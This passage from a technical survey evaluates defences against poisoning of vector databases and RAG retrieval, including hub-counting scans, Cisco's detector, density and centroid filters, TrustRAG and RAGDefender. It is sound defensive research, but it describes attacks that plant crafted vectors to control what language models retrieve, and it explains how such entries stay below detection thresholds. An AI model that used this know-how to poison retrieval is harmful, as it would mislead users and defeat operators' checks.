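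Inserting duplicates is the most plausible way to turn an accidental failure into an attack. Anyone who can upload documents can usually upload the same one many times, which was enough to cause the Lucene users' problem. A user who can edit or delete their own entries could also replace them repeatedly, making the index repair the surrounding links each time, and this might cut off neighbouring entries. Xiao and colleagues' test used random deletions, so it does not show how many replacements an attacker would need.

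Some theoretical work covers adversaries, but for different indexes. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2026) considers an adversary who chooses the dataset and then picks each query after seeing the earlier answers. Its methods work for any dataset and use hashing, which puts nearby vectors into the same bucket with high probability. They allow insertions and deletions only if the adversary fixes them in advance, so they do not cover an attacker who inserts entries in response to search results.

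### Signals an operator can watch

Operators can detect this kind of damage without knowing whether someone caused it deliberately. Three measurements cover most of it:

- **Recall on a fixed set of queries, checked against exact search.** At the speed that Chen and colleagues measured on 500,000 documents, exact search for 1,000 queries would take about 70 seconds. The operator must recompute the exact answers after each update, or normal changes to the data will look like damage.
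- **Nodes that a search cannot reach.** Counting nodes without incoming links is simple, but it misses a group whose members link only to one another. Following links from the entry point finds these too. Apache Lucene's *Class HnswUtil* includes a check of this kind for use in tests.
- **Distance computations per query, with ef_search held constant.** This count is a better measure of the search's work than response time, which also depends on how busy the machine is.

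Each measurement misses some kinds of damage. The table shows what to expect from the way each problem arises.

| Problem | Average recall | Reachability check | Distance computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few unreachable entries | Almost unchanged | Finds them | Almost unchanged |
| A trap like Indyk and Xu's | Falls only if the test includes affected queries | Finds nothing, because a path to the answer exists | Little change |
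| A large group of duplicates | May fall | Finds the group if it is cut off | May rise |
| Crafted entries that outrank legitimate ones | May stay high, because exact search returns them too | Finds nothing | Little change |

Rebuilding the index from the current entries removes the damage that past deletions and replacements left in the graph. It does not help when the arrangement of the vectors causes the problem, as with duplicates or a constructed trap, because the same data will produce a similar graph.

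## Can crafted vectors be found by counting how often they are retrieved?

A vector that appears in the results of many unrelated queries has a high k-occurrence, so a defender can measure k-occurrence and investigate the entries with the highest values. This works well against a few strong hubs if the defender's test queries resemble those of real users, but it works poorly against groups of entries that each appear for only a few queries.

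A scan has four steps:

1. Choose probe queries, which the defender runs only to see what the index returns. They can be real queries, stored vectors or cluster centroids.
2. Retrieve the top k entries for each probe.
3. Count each entry's hits, meaning the number of probes that retrieved it.
4. Flag the entries with unusually high counts.

With 10,000 probes and k = 20, there are 200,000 hits, whatever the size of the collection. The average is 40 hits per entry in a collection of 5,000, but only 0.2 in a collection of a million, where at least 80% of entries get no hits.

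### What counts as unusually high

Suppose nine entries have the counts 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 40. The ordinary z-score subtracts the mean from a count and divides by the standard deviation. Here the mean is 6.2 and the standard deviation is 12.0, so the last entry scores only 2.8, which falls below a typical cut-off of 3 and is not flagged. The outlier has inflated both the mean and the standard deviation. With nine entries, no count can score above √8, or about 2.83, however large it is.

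A robust z-score replaces the mean with the median, which is 2, and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of the counts from their median. Those distances are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and 38, so the MAD is 1. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The last entry scores (40 − 2) / 1.4826, or about 25.6.

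In a large collection, one outlier barely moves the mean, but many outliers can raise the mean and standard deviation enough that none of them stands out. If a share p of the entries all have one high count and the rest all have one low count, the high ones have an ordinary z-score of √((1 − p)/p), however high their count is. That is about 10 when p is 1% and only 3 when p is 10%. The median stays at the low count until the high entries make up half the collection.

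If more than half the entries have the same count, the MAD is zero and the score requires division by zero. This happens in any large scan where most entries get no hits. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma avoid this in their per-topic scores by never dividing by less than the equivalent of one hit. But when the median is also zero, such a score is just the number of hits, so the robust formula adds nothing to the raw count.

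### Cisco's detector

The best-documented scanner is an open-source tool from Cisco, first called HubScan. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe and test it in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*. The tool draws probes from randomly chosen stored vectors, centroids of clusters of stored vectors and, if the operator has them, real queries. A hit counts for more if the entry ranks near the top of the list or lies very close to the probe. The tool then combines several signals into one score.

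| Signal | What it measures | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hubness | Robust z-score of the weighted hits | 1.0 |
| Domain hub | The same, for queries on one subject | 0.5 |
| Cross-modal | Hits from queries in another medium, such as text queries that retrieve an image | 0.5 |
| Cluster spread | How evenly the hits are spread over clusters of queries | 0.3 |
| Stability | How many hits remain after small random changes to the queries | 0.2 |

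Cluster spread is the normalised entropy of an entry's hits across n clusters. If a share pᵢ of the hits comes from cluster i, the score is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln n. With four clusters, an entry scores 1 if its hits are split equally among them, 0.23 if 90% come from one cluster and 10% from another, and 0 if all come from one cluster. A document about mortgages should match mainly questions about mortgages, so a high score suggests a vector built to match questions on every topic.

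The stability test adds random noise to the queries and searches again, but only for the 200 entries with the highest hubness scores. Habler and colleagues treat high stability as a sign of a hub, because a central vector should stay close to a query that moves slightly. In their experiment, noise changed the hit counts of hubs made with Zhang and colleagues' optimisation method by less than 4%, but changed those of hubs made by averaging varied documents by up to 68%. Habler and colleagues conclude that the test catches the second type. But the tool gives stable entries a higher score, so an unstable hub would look less suspicious unless the operator also looks for low values.

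That experiment also added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 to each coordinate, 15 times the tool's default of 0.01. For a 512-dimensional query, this lowers the cosine similarity to the original from about 0.98 to about 0.28, so the experiment was closer to a test with new, random queries than to one with slightly altered ones.

### Results on planted hubs

Habler and colleagues planted hubs in three small collections: Food-101 (pictures of dishes), MS-COCO (everyday photographs) and FiQA (financial text). They did not optimise the hubs to evade the detector. Each scan used up to 10,000 probes, half random stored vectors and half centroids, with k = 20. The alert budget is the share of the collection that the operator is willing to review, starting with the highest-scoring vectors.

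| Collection | Entries | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Entries reviewed | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |
| Food-101 | 5,010 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 |
| MS-COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |
| MS-COCO | 5,008 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 |
| FiQA | 5,005 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 5 |

The tool therefore found 90% of the image hubs at a budget of 0.2% and all of them at 0.4%. Each collection had only ten hubs, so missing one lowers the detection rate by ten percentage points.

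On Food-101, the hubness score, which is based on hit counts, found eight of the ten hubs on its own at a budget of 0.2%. Adding cluster spread raised this to all ten, compared with nine for the full set of signals in the main test. Cluster spread helps only against hubs that attract queries on every subject, which scored 0.92 on this measure, compared with 0.06 for hubs aimed at a single subject.

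The hubness score also became worse at separating crafted entries from legitimate ones when hubs made up more of the collection. Habler and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a random crafted entry scores higher than a random legitimate one. In five collections, including computer code and medical abstracts, the AUC was 1.00 when hubs made up at most 2% of the entries. With 10% hubs, it ranged from 0.76 for code to 1.00 for MS-COCO. They attribute the drop to numerous hubs shifting the baseline. Hubs probably also displace one another, because each probe retrieves only 20 entries. When hundreds of hubs are equally central, some may get few hits.

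### Scanning one subject at a time

A hub aimed at one subject can rank below legitimate entries that appear for queries on many subjects. Habler and colleagues tested this with 10 crafted hubs aimed at particular subjects and 15 harmless hubs with broad appeal. They reviewed the top ten entries from a scan over all subjects, and all were harmless. The crafted hubs ranked not far below, with an AUC of 0.995, but were missed because only ten entries were reviewed. When they used only queries on the targeted subject, they found all ten crafted hubs.

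An operator does not usually know which subject an attacker has chosen, so they must scan them all. If they allow alerts on 0.2% of entries for each of 100 subjects, a collection of a million entries could produce up to 200,000 alerts, less any repeats.

Pathak and Sharma found no reliable benefit from scoring each topic separately. They ran Cisco's tool on 100,000 documents, using real queries and topic centroids as probes. It found every crafted hub with or without its per-topic mode, so the mode could not find any more. In the main tests of five embedding models, their own per-topic score caught no hubs that an overall count missed. The average query on a topic had a cosine similarity of 0.47 to 0.96 with the average of all queries, depending on the model, so a vector close to one topic's queries tended to attract queries on other topics too.

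TREC-COVID, a specialised collection with only 50 queries, was an exception. A crafted hub there could dominate the subject and escape both methods. The per-topic score did worse because legitimate documents on such a narrow subject are also retrieved for many of its queries. Scanning by subject therefore seems most useful where subjects are clearly separate, and it needs enough probes for each one.

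### How many alerts an operator must review

A scan that flags 0.2% of entries for review produces ten alerts in a collection of 5,000, but 2,000 in a collection of a million. Reviewing 2,000 alerts at two minutes each takes about 67 hours. If the larger collection contains ten crafted hubs and the scan finds them all, the other 1,990 alerts are still false.

By default, Cisco's tool labels entries at or above the 99th percentile as high risk and those between the 98th and 99th as medium risk. This rule flags the same share of any collection, whether or not someone has attacked it. In a clean collection of a million entries, it would label about 10,000 as high risk and another 10,000 as medium risk.

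A fixed threshold avoids this problem if scores are comparable across collections. To find a suitable one, Habler and colleagues scanned a million MSMARCO passages without planting any hubs. The 99th percentile of the scores was 2.3, the 99.9th was 5.0, and no passage reached 10. The planted hubs in the earlier tests scored between 13 and 17, so Habler and colleagues suggest investigating anything above 10.

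The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the planted hubs' scores came from collections of about 5,000 entries. In the image collections, an entry got about 40 hits on average. With the same number of probes, a passage in the million-entry scan would get 0.2 on average. A hub that appears for a third of all probes would probably stand out in a collection of either size, but the test doesn't show whether a weaker hub would score above 10 among a million entries.

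Many of the false alerts will be natural hubs. Pathak and Sharma applied a similar count to documents before they enter the index, with a threshold that flagged about 1% of ordinary documents. A document needed to reach the top ten for only about 4 of 5,571 probes to be flagged. They defined natural hubs as the 1% of documents that queries retrieved most often. The threshold flagged 86% of these hubs in a collection of financial and medical text and 94% in one of general web text. It flagged broad overviews and definitions about as often as random documents.

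A high count is therefore a reason to inspect an entry, but deleting high-count entries automatically would remove some of the ones users retrieve most. Chang, Habler and Narajala, who announced the tool on Cisco's blog, recommend scanning flagged documents for malicious content.

### Why the choice of probes decides the result

Li and colleagues tested a simpler filter against their Black-Hole Attack, which places many vectors at the centres of clusters. They divided the stored vectors into clusters and used 0.1% of each cluster as probes, with at least one from each. Because most entries get no hits, they calculated the median from the positive counts only, then removed every entry with more than twice that median. This median is at least 1, so an entry needs at least three hits to be removed.

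The table gives malicious occupancy (MO@10) before and after filtering. The first version of the attack places the crafted vectors at the centres of document clusters, and the second places them at the centres of clusters of public queries.

| Collection | Document clusters, before | After | Query clusters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76.97% | 7.09% | 93.36% | 91.90% |
| MSMARCO | 54.87% | 1.50% | 38.99% | 17.37% |
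| NQ | 52.91% | 1.63% | 81.45% | 68.13% |

The filter almost eliminated the first version and did little damage to ordinary searches, where recall stayed between 94.5% and 96.3%. On HotpotQA, it had almost no effect on the second version, even though that version's vectors were the stronger hubs for real queries, filling more than nine of every ten places.

A scan that uses only documents as probes can miss a crafted vector because questions and documents occupy different regions of the embedding space. Suppose a typical document has a cosine of 0.8 with its nearest fellow documents and 0.5 with a crafted vector placed among questions. Searching with such documents returns other documents, so the scan records no retrievals of the crafted vector. A user's question, however, might have a cosine of 0.75 with the crafted vector and only 0.6 with the nearest document, so the crafted vector would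 rank first.

The separation between query and document embeddings that makes documents fail as probes also makes the attack strong. Documents would make good probes in collections such as Quora and ArguAna, where queries and documents have similar embeddings, but the attack is least dangerous there.

Cisco's default mix has the same potential weakness, because its centroids also come from stored vectors. Those centroids should be very good at finding the first version of the Black-Hole Attack, since they lie almost exactly where the attacker places its vectors. But they are no closer to the queries than other document-based probes. The tool's good results on small collections do not rule out this weakness, because in those collections a single central vector is retrieved for both stored vectors and queries.

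A defender can run many probes quickly by using approximate search. On the three collections in the table, the filter's probes took 2,000 to 25,000 seconds with exact search but 2 to 6 seconds with HNSW, an approximate method. Approximate search can miss entries, but it returns nearly the same results that users see.

### Would real query logs solve the problem?

Probes taken from a log of real queries should find crafted vectors that document probes miss, because they lie where users' queries lie. Li and colleagues tested their filter only with stored vectors as probes. The closest evidence comes from Pathak and Sharma's *When Global Gating Is Enough*, which used real queries for most of the probes and a separate set of queries on the same topics to build the crafted hubs. Counting retrievals found every hub designed to attract queries on all subjects.

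The log also has to be long enough. In the main experiment on HotpotQA, the attacker inserted about 52,000 vectors. If these fill 93.4% of the top-ten places, each one appears in the results of about one query in 5,600 on average. In a log of 5,000 queries, each crafted vector would therefore average less than one hit. With 100,000 queries, each would average about 18 hits, compared with about 0.2 for a document in a clean collection the size of HotpotQA. Natural hubs would still trigger some of the alerts.

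Near-identical vectors split the hits among themselves. If 17 crafted vectors surround one centre and only 10 fit in the results, each appears in at most about 59% of the lists that the group dominates. Retrieving more results per probe reduces this effect, as does grouping close copies and counting hits for the whole group. Cisco's tool looks for near-duplicates but gives less weight to large groups because they are often legitimate boilerplate. This weighting might help an attacker who inserts many copies.

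Using more of the available queries also makes the sampled count more accurate. Pathak and Sharma compared their count with a full count over all 10,200 queries in their test collection. The rank correlation between the two was 0.77 with about half the queries, 0.92 with 8,000, and 0.98 with all of them.

Even with a complete log, some attacks do not produce hubs. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma placed ten documents around a single target query. Each was retrieved for few other queries, so its count stayed low. In about half of cases, a single document placed exactly on the target query would stay below their detection threshold. In most of the remaining cases, moving it slightly away from the average query was enough to avoid detection, and its cosine similarity with the target stayed at about 0.99.

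A log can still help if the defender looks for the opposite pattern. Pathak and Sharma flagged groups of recently added documents that dominated one query's results but appeared for few other queries in the log. Legitimate new documents on a subject should appear for many different questions. In a test on 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, their method found every attack with a false-positive rate of 1%. The best classifier they could train without the log found 4.2% of attacks at the same false-positive rate.

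This method depends on how often real users ask the queries that an entry answers. It works less well when the target query is popular, because many genuine searches then retrieve the crafted group too. Pathak and Sharma point out that an attacker could also add documents slowly enough that they no longer look new, spread them over several popular queries, or send fake queries to create demand. Fake queries could also undermine ordinary counting, since enough of them on one subject could make legitimate documents look like hubs. A defender who relies on logs must therefore also judge which queries are genuine.

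### Groups aimed at one topic

Chen and colleagues tested two frequency measures against their Hub-Satellite attack, which spreads 40 or 60 documents over one topic in a collection of two million. The first was k-occurrence, estimated from a sample. The second was in-degree on layer 0, the number of links to a node in the bottom layer of the HNSW graph. They set the thresholds using legitimate documents, aiming for a false-positive rate of 1%.

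| Measure | Crafted documents found | Actual false-positive rate | Legitimate documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-occurrence, k = 20 | 0% | 0.706% | about 14,000 |
| Layer-0 in-degree | 0% | about 0.95% | about 19,000 |

Changing k or the threshold did not help.

A count over all subjects misses a group of crafted documents aimed at one subject, because few probes concern that subject. Suppose that one query in 1,000 is about treating diabetes. Of 10,000 probes, ten would be about it, and with a k of 20 they would return 200 results in total. Even if 40 crafted documents took up all 200, they would average only five hits each. The natural hubs in Pathak and Sharma's much smaller collection typically got about six hits from 5,571 probes. By contrast, a hub that appears for 84% of all queries would get 8,400 hits from 10,000 probes.

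In-degree can be computed without probes because the index already stores the links, and a node that many others choose as a neighbour is likely to be a hub. But a crafted document can be well connected within a small group without having an extreme in-degree for the whole collection. With M set to 16, as in this experiment, a node can have up to 32 outgoing links on layer 0, so the average in-degree can be as high as 32. A member of a 40-document group can receive at most 39 links from the others, and HNSW's neighbour-selection rule limits how many links an outside node makes to a tight group.

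In-degree should also miss the crafted vectors that document probes miss, since only stored vectors create links. A crafted vector that lies among queries and far from documents would receive few links, even if many users' searches return it. Chen and colleagues tested in-degree only on their own attack, so in-degree may still work against a few strong hubs placed among documents.

Scanning one topic at a time would make the Hub-Satellite documents more visible. With 40 crafted documents, 72.5% of the 5,000 test queries on each topic returned at least one in the top five. That is an average of 91 to 453 hits per crafted document, depending on how many appeared in each list. Whether these counts would stand out depends on how often the same queries retrieve the topic's best legitimate documents. Chen and colleagues calibrated their thresholds for the whole collection, so their result does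 not show whether they would.

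## What does the density around a vector reveal?

A density scan measures how close the stored vectors lie to one another, so it needs no queries, unlike a count of retrievals. It can find tight groups of crafted entries, but legitimate documents form tight groups too, and a single crafted vector can have an ordinary density.

### Measures of density

The simplest measure of density is the distance from a vector to its k-th nearest neighbour, called the k-distance. A small k-distance means a dense neighbourhood. With cosine similarity, the usual equivalent is the mean similarity to the k nearest neighbours, where a high value means a dense neighbourhood.

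What counts as a normal distance varies within a collection. Product listings may lie very close together, while essays lie far apart. The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel, Ng and Sander introduced in 2000, therefore compares a vector's density with that of its neighbours:

1. For each of the k nearest neighbours, take either its distance from the vector or the neighbour's own k-distance, whichever is larger. This is the reachability distance.
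2. Average these k values. The vector's density is 1 divided by the average.
3. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the density of the vector.

An LOF near 1 means that the vector is about as densely surrounded as its neighbours, and a value well above 1 means that it is isolated. Suppose that seven ordinary entries lie on a line at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 60, one entry lies alone at 100, and three near-copies lie at 200, 201 and 202. With k = 2, the measures give these values:

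| Entry | k-distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary entry at 30 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Isolated entry at 100 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Near-copies at 200, 201 and 202 | 1 or 2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

The isolated entry has an average reachability distance of 45, compared with 15 for each of its two neighbours, so its LOF is 3. LOF does not pick out the near-copies, because each is about as densely surrounded as the others. Their small k-distances do distinguish them, but only if k is small enough. With k = 3, each copy's third neighbour is the entry at 100, so the copies' k-distances rise to between 100 and 102, the largest in the collection.

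The same problem arises with real attacks. If the Black-Hole Attack places 17 vectors around a centre, a scan with k = 10 measures distances within the group, while a scan with k = 20 measures the distance to documents outside it.

### Dense groups, isolated entries and central entries

Crafted entries can be unusually close to their neighbours or unusually far from them. Flagging small k-distances finds tight groups but misses isolated entries, and flagging large k-distances does the reverse. Using both thresholds combines their false alarms and still misses a single vector at a centroid.

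A vector placed at a centroid is not isolated by these measures, even though the region around it is nearly empty. In the earlier example of 768-dimensional Gaussian data, a typical stored vector is about 28 units from the centre and about 34 from the nearest other stored vector. A crafted vector at the centre therefore has a somewhat smaller k-distance than ordinary entries. Its LOF stays near 1 because the reachability distance replaces its short distances with its neighbours' longer k-distances. Its closeness to the centroid distinguishes it, but a defender has to measure that separately.

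The table shows what to expect from the geometry, assuming that k is smaller than the size of any crafted group.

| Crafted entries | k-distance | LOF | Distance to the nearest cluster centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many near-copies at a cluster centre | Very small | Near 1 | Very small |
| One vector at a cluster centre | Slightly small | Near 1 | Very small |
| Several documents written for one question | Small | Near 1 | Often ordinary |
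| One vector placed among queries, away from documents | Large | Above 1 | Large |

Published defences also look for opposite signs of a crafted document. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) includes an exploratory test that treats a document as more suspicious the farther it lies from the centroid of the whole collection, because a document written for one query may not resemble the rest. SeCon-RAG, described below, flags documents that are too close to the centre of a cluster.

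Most of the evidence concerns groups of documents written for one question. *GuardRAG* (2026) examined 900 cases from three attacks and three datasets, and in 896 the crafted documents were closer to one another than to the legitimate documents retrieved with them. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among crafted passages and 0.309 among legitimate ones. *BiRD* (2026) suggests that this happens because attackers move every document towards the same query while limiting how much they change each one, so the documents end up in nearly the same place.

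Comparing crafted documents with random ones makes detection look easier than it is. *CleanBase* (2026) found that crafted documents for the same question formed tight clusters among 2.68 million legitimate ones, but its baseline was the similarity between randomly chosen documents. Random documents usually concern different subjects, so any group about one question would look tight by comparison. A fairer baseline would be legitimate documents that answer the same question. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) warns that relevant legitimate documents and crafted ones both lie close to the query, so a test based only on embeddings can confuse them.

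### SeCon-RAG: closeness to a cluster centre

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the whole collection into clusters and flags every document whose similarity to its cluster's centre exceeds a threshold. A language model then extracts the people, things and relations that a document mentions and compares them with those in ten human-verified documents. The system removes a document only if both filters flag it. After retrieval, another language-model step discards documents that conflict with the user's question, one another or the model's own knowledge.

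Si and colleagues tested the system on PoisonedRAG and on a prompt-injection attack. Under the heaviest PoisonedRAG setting, the share of questions that received the attacker's answer fell from 81.8% without a defence to 2.4% with the system, using GPT-4o on HotpotQA. These figures measure only the final answers, so they do not show how many crafted documents the centroid filter caught.

The language model seems to provide most of the protection. In a test with a smaller model, Mistral-12B, the complete system let the attacker's answer through for 8% of HotpotQA questions. This rose to 25% without the two filters on the collection and to 56% without the check on retrieved documents.

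The centroid filter also seems poorly matched to PoisonedRAG. Si and colleagues reason that documents written for the same question form a tight group, but that group need not lie at the centre of a cluster. If HotpotQA is divided into 10,000 clusters, each holds about 520 documents on average, so five crafted documents move a cluster's centre only about 1% of the way towards them.

The filter is much better suited to detecting the Black-Hole Attack, which deliberately places vectors at cluster centres. Li and colleagues tested the filter on HotpotQA with 10,000 clusters. It flagged 98.3% of the crafted vectors when the attacker exported the whole database, but only 13.5% when the attacker used public queries. The filter checks only the centres of document clusters, which are seldom close to the centres of query clusters.

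These rates are for the centroid filter alone. The complete rule cannot remove more, because it removes an entry only if the language-model filter also flags it, and an attacker who writes raw vectors can attach any text to them, including text that passes that filter. A defender with a log of real queries could also cluster those queries and flag entries near the cluster centres. This should find more of the vectors built from public queries, but Li and colleagues did not test it.

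### TrustRAG: two groups in each list of results

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looks for groups only among the documents retrieved for one query. It splits these documents into two clusters and treats the denser one as suspicious. It then checks how similar the documents in that cluster are and how many words they share. If they share few words, it keeps them, since a crafted document and a legitimate one usually have less text in common than two crafted ones. A language model then compares the remaining documents with its own knowledge and writes the answer.

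The table shows their results for the clustering stage against PoisonedRAG, using embeddings from a BGE model and retrieving five documents per question. The first figure is the F1 score for detecting crafted documents, which is high only if the filter finds most of them and flags few legitimate ones. The second is the share of legitimate documents the filter kept.

| Crafted documents inserted per question | NQ | HotpotQA | MSMARCO |
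|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.1 / – | 99.6 / – | 94.2 / – |
| 2 | 89.5 / 91.0% | 90.2 / 82.3% | 73.4 / 69.3% |
| 1 | 3.0 / 86.3% | 9.7 / 80.5% | 5.0 / 66.0% |
| 0 | – / 87.6% | – / 81.0% | – / 66.8% |

The filter almost never detects a single crafted document, because there is no similar document to group it with. Zhou, Lee and colleagues accept this and leave such documents to the language model. Removing the test for shared wording raises the F1 score for a single crafted document on NQ to 27.5, but the filter then keeps only 51.4% of legitimate documents when there is no attack. Clustering can split any list in two, so a rule that always discards one cluster loses about half the documents in a clean list.

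The complete TrustRAG system did well in an independent test. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against it on NQ, and none achieved its aim for more than 6% of questions. However, under an attack called Phantom, which failed even without a defence, TrustRAG lowered the share of correct answers from 99% to 82%. The test does not show whether the clustering or the language model caused the loss.

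Li and colleagues tested the clustering against the Black-Hole Attack by applying it to the top ten results. It flagged 73.7% of the crafted vectors when the attacker had exported the database and 58.3% when the attacker had used public queries. These rates are less useful than they sound because the attack leaves few legitimate documents in the list to begin with. The next table applies the rates to the average list for Contriever on HotpotQA.

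| Attacker's data | Crafted before | Legitimate before | Crafted after | Legitimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full export | 7.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | At most 2.3 |
| Public queries | 9.3 | 0.7 | 3.9 | At most 0.7 |

With public queries, at least 85% of the remaining results would still be crafted. If all ten results are crafted, the filter splits them into two clusters and discards only one. Retrieving more documents before filtering would help if legitimate ones ranked just below the crafted group. The filter also leaves the crafted vectors in the database, so it must find them again for every query.

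Zhou, Lee and colleagues inserted at most five documents per question. The Black-Hole Attack inserts more crafted vectors than the retrieved list can hold, so the filter receives few legitimate documents or none.

### RAGDefender: estimating how many results are crafted

Kim and colleagues' system, RAGDefender, also works on the results for one query but requires no language model. For questions that a single passage can answer, it follows these steps:

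1. Divide the retrieved passages into two clusters.
2. Find the five most important words in the list, and count the passages that contain at least three of them.
3. If more than half the passages do, assume that the larger cluster is crafted. Otherwise, assume that the smaller one is.
4. Use the size of that cluster as the number of passages to remove.
5. Remove that many passages, choosing those that appear most often among the most similar pairs.

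Each cluster contains at least one passage, so this procedure always removes something, even when there is no attack. With five results, it removes between one and four.

Kim and colleagues tested the filter on PoisonedRAG and two other attacks, mostly with at least as many crafted passages as legitimate ones. On NQ with the Gemini model, with four crafted passages for every legitimate one, the attacker's answer appeared for 89% of questions without the filter and 2% with it. The filter found 94% of the 20 crafted passages per question. It flagged 21.4 passages on average, so it must also have flagged about 2.6 of the five legitimate ones.

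Chen and colleagues got very different results when they applied RAGDefender to the top five results of their Hub-Satellite attack.

| Crafted documents in the top five | Crafted documents removed | Legitimate documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 21% to 24% | 61% to 63% |
| None | – | About 79% |

When one result was crafted, the filter was far more likely to remove a legitimate document than the crafted one. It removes passages that closely resemble others in the list, and in this test the legitimate documents probably resembled one another more than they resembled the crafted one.

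On clean lists, it removed an average of almost four of the five documents, and its rules allow it to remove at most four. The word count must therefore have flagged the larger cluster nearly every time. Legitimate results about one topic share important words, so this step wrongly flags relevant documents as malicious.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless report almost no loss of accuracy without an attack. Accuracy on NQ fell by 2% for Gemini and did not fall measurably for the other models. Their test lists contained one passage with the answer and four loosely related ones, so removing the others does little harm if the passage with the answer remains. Chen and colleagues instead used questions that asked for advice and comparisons, which may take several documents to answer.

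The attacks differed too. Kim and colleagues mostly faced many similar passages about one question, whereas a Satellite is written for one part of a topic and may appear in the results alone. When they inserted only one crafted passage, on HotpotQA with the Vicuna-7B model, the attacker's answer appeared for 20% of questions.

### Legitimate documents that form dense groups

Many ordinary documents are nearly identical. Invoices and support replies follow templates, shops list the same shirt in ten colours, and news sites republish agency stories. Systems that cut documents into overlapping pieces also create similar neighbours. A bulk upload can add thousands of such entries at once, as an attacker might.

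Legitimate groups of near-copies can easily outnumber crafted ones. Suppose that 2% of a million entries belong to such legitimate groups and that an attacker adds 50 crafted documents. A scan that finds every dense group would flag 20,050 entries, of which about 0.25% would be crafted. A stricter threshold may not help, because exact copies of a legitimate page are closer together than crafted documents with different wording.

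Standard question-answering collections understate this problem. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that most NQ questions retrieve only one text with the correct answer, so the rest of the list is varied. When they expanded NQ and four other collections with more texts containing correct answers, the lists included several relevant documents and were more similar to the query. A company's collection may look more like these expanded versions, with the same policy appearing in a manual, a training course and several e-mails. Even among standard collections, TrustRAG's false-alarm rate varies. On clean lists, it discarded about 12% of documents from NQ and 33% from MSMARCO, whose passages come from the web.

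Merging exact copies before measuring density removes the easiest false alarms. *GuardRAG* removes duplicates before it clusters the results, and it first retrieves extra documents so that the list does not become too short. Merging also prevents an attacker from filling a list with identical text, but not with reworded copies. A reviewer can use density to choose which of the remaining entries to read together, but must check their content and origin to decide whether they are malicious.

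### Approximate neighbours and compressed vectors

A scan of a large collection usually has to use approximate search. If the search misses a true neighbour, the next one takes its place, so the measured k-distance can be too large but never too small. The error is usually minor, because consecutive neighbours, such as the tenth and eleventh, tend to be about equally far away. It can be large when k is close to the size of a group of near-copies. In a group of 17, each vector has 16 others nearby, so with k = 16 a single miss moves the measured k-th neighbour outside the group. Choosing a k well below the size of the groups of interest avoids this.

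The defender should measure density by running a search for each vector, not by reading the links in the HNSW graph. Reading the links would be faster but misleading, because HNSW's rule for choosing neighbours often skips the near-copies that the scan is meant to find.

Compression introduces a different error. Product quantisation, a common method, cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the closest entry in a small table. Vectors whose pieces are replaced by the same entries become indistinguishable, so documents that are only similar can look like copies. Other distances can come out too large or too small. A defender can use the compressed vectors to find candidates, then recalculate the distances using the original vectors if the system has kept them.

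### The cost of a scan

At the speeds Chen and colleagues measured on 500,000 documents, finding every document's neighbours would take almost ten hours with exact search and about six minutes with HNSW. With ten times as many documents, exact search would take a hundred times as long, or about 41 days, because there would be ten times as many searches and each would take ten times as long. Running searches in parallel would shorten all these times.

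Once the scan has found the neighbours, calculating LOF adds little work. A centroid filter needs a clustering of the collection and then one comparison per document. SeCon-RAG's language-model filter takes much more computation per document, but because both filters must agree, it only needs to run on the documents that the centroid filter flags.

Filters on retrieved results avoid scanning the collection but delay every query. RAGDefender took about 0.77 seconds per query on an ordinary processor. Zhou, Lee and colleagues measured that answering took 1.3 to 1.4 times as long with TrustRAG's clustering stage as without a defence, and about twice as long with the complete system.

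## Can new vectors be compared with trusted reference data?

A defender who trusts part of a collection can use two-sample tests to check whether a batch of new vectors could have come from the same distribution as the trusted part. These tests can detect a crafted group that makes up a large share of the batch. They lose power quickly when legitimate entries outnumber the group, and ordinary changes in the data also trigger them. Few researchers have tried them on poisoned embeddings, so much of the evidence comes from other fields, mainly image classification.

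### The tests and their thresholds

Each test measures the difference between two sets of vectors as a single number and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold to limit the probability of a false alarm, often to 5%, when both sets come from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses a single number for each vector, such as its distance to the centroid. It compares the share of reference vectors below each possible value with the share of new vectors below it, and takes the largest gap. For large sets of m and n vectors, the 5% threshold for this gap is about 1.36√(1/m + 1/n), or 0.045 for 1,000 new vectors and 10,000 reference vectors. A defender can also test each of K coordinates separately and raise an alarm if any result is significant at the 5%/K level, which is known as the Bonferroni correction. On image data, Rabanser, Günnemann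 and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found that this method did about as well as tests on all coordinates together.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector x lies from the reference mean μ, relative to how much the reference data vary in that direction. Its square is (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix. If the data have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a vector 10 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 along the wide direction and 10 along the narrow one. Because every vector gets its own distance, the threshold can be a percentile of the reference distances.

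Energy distance compares average distances between and within the two sets. If X and X′ are random reference vectors and Y and Y′ are random new ones, it equals

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

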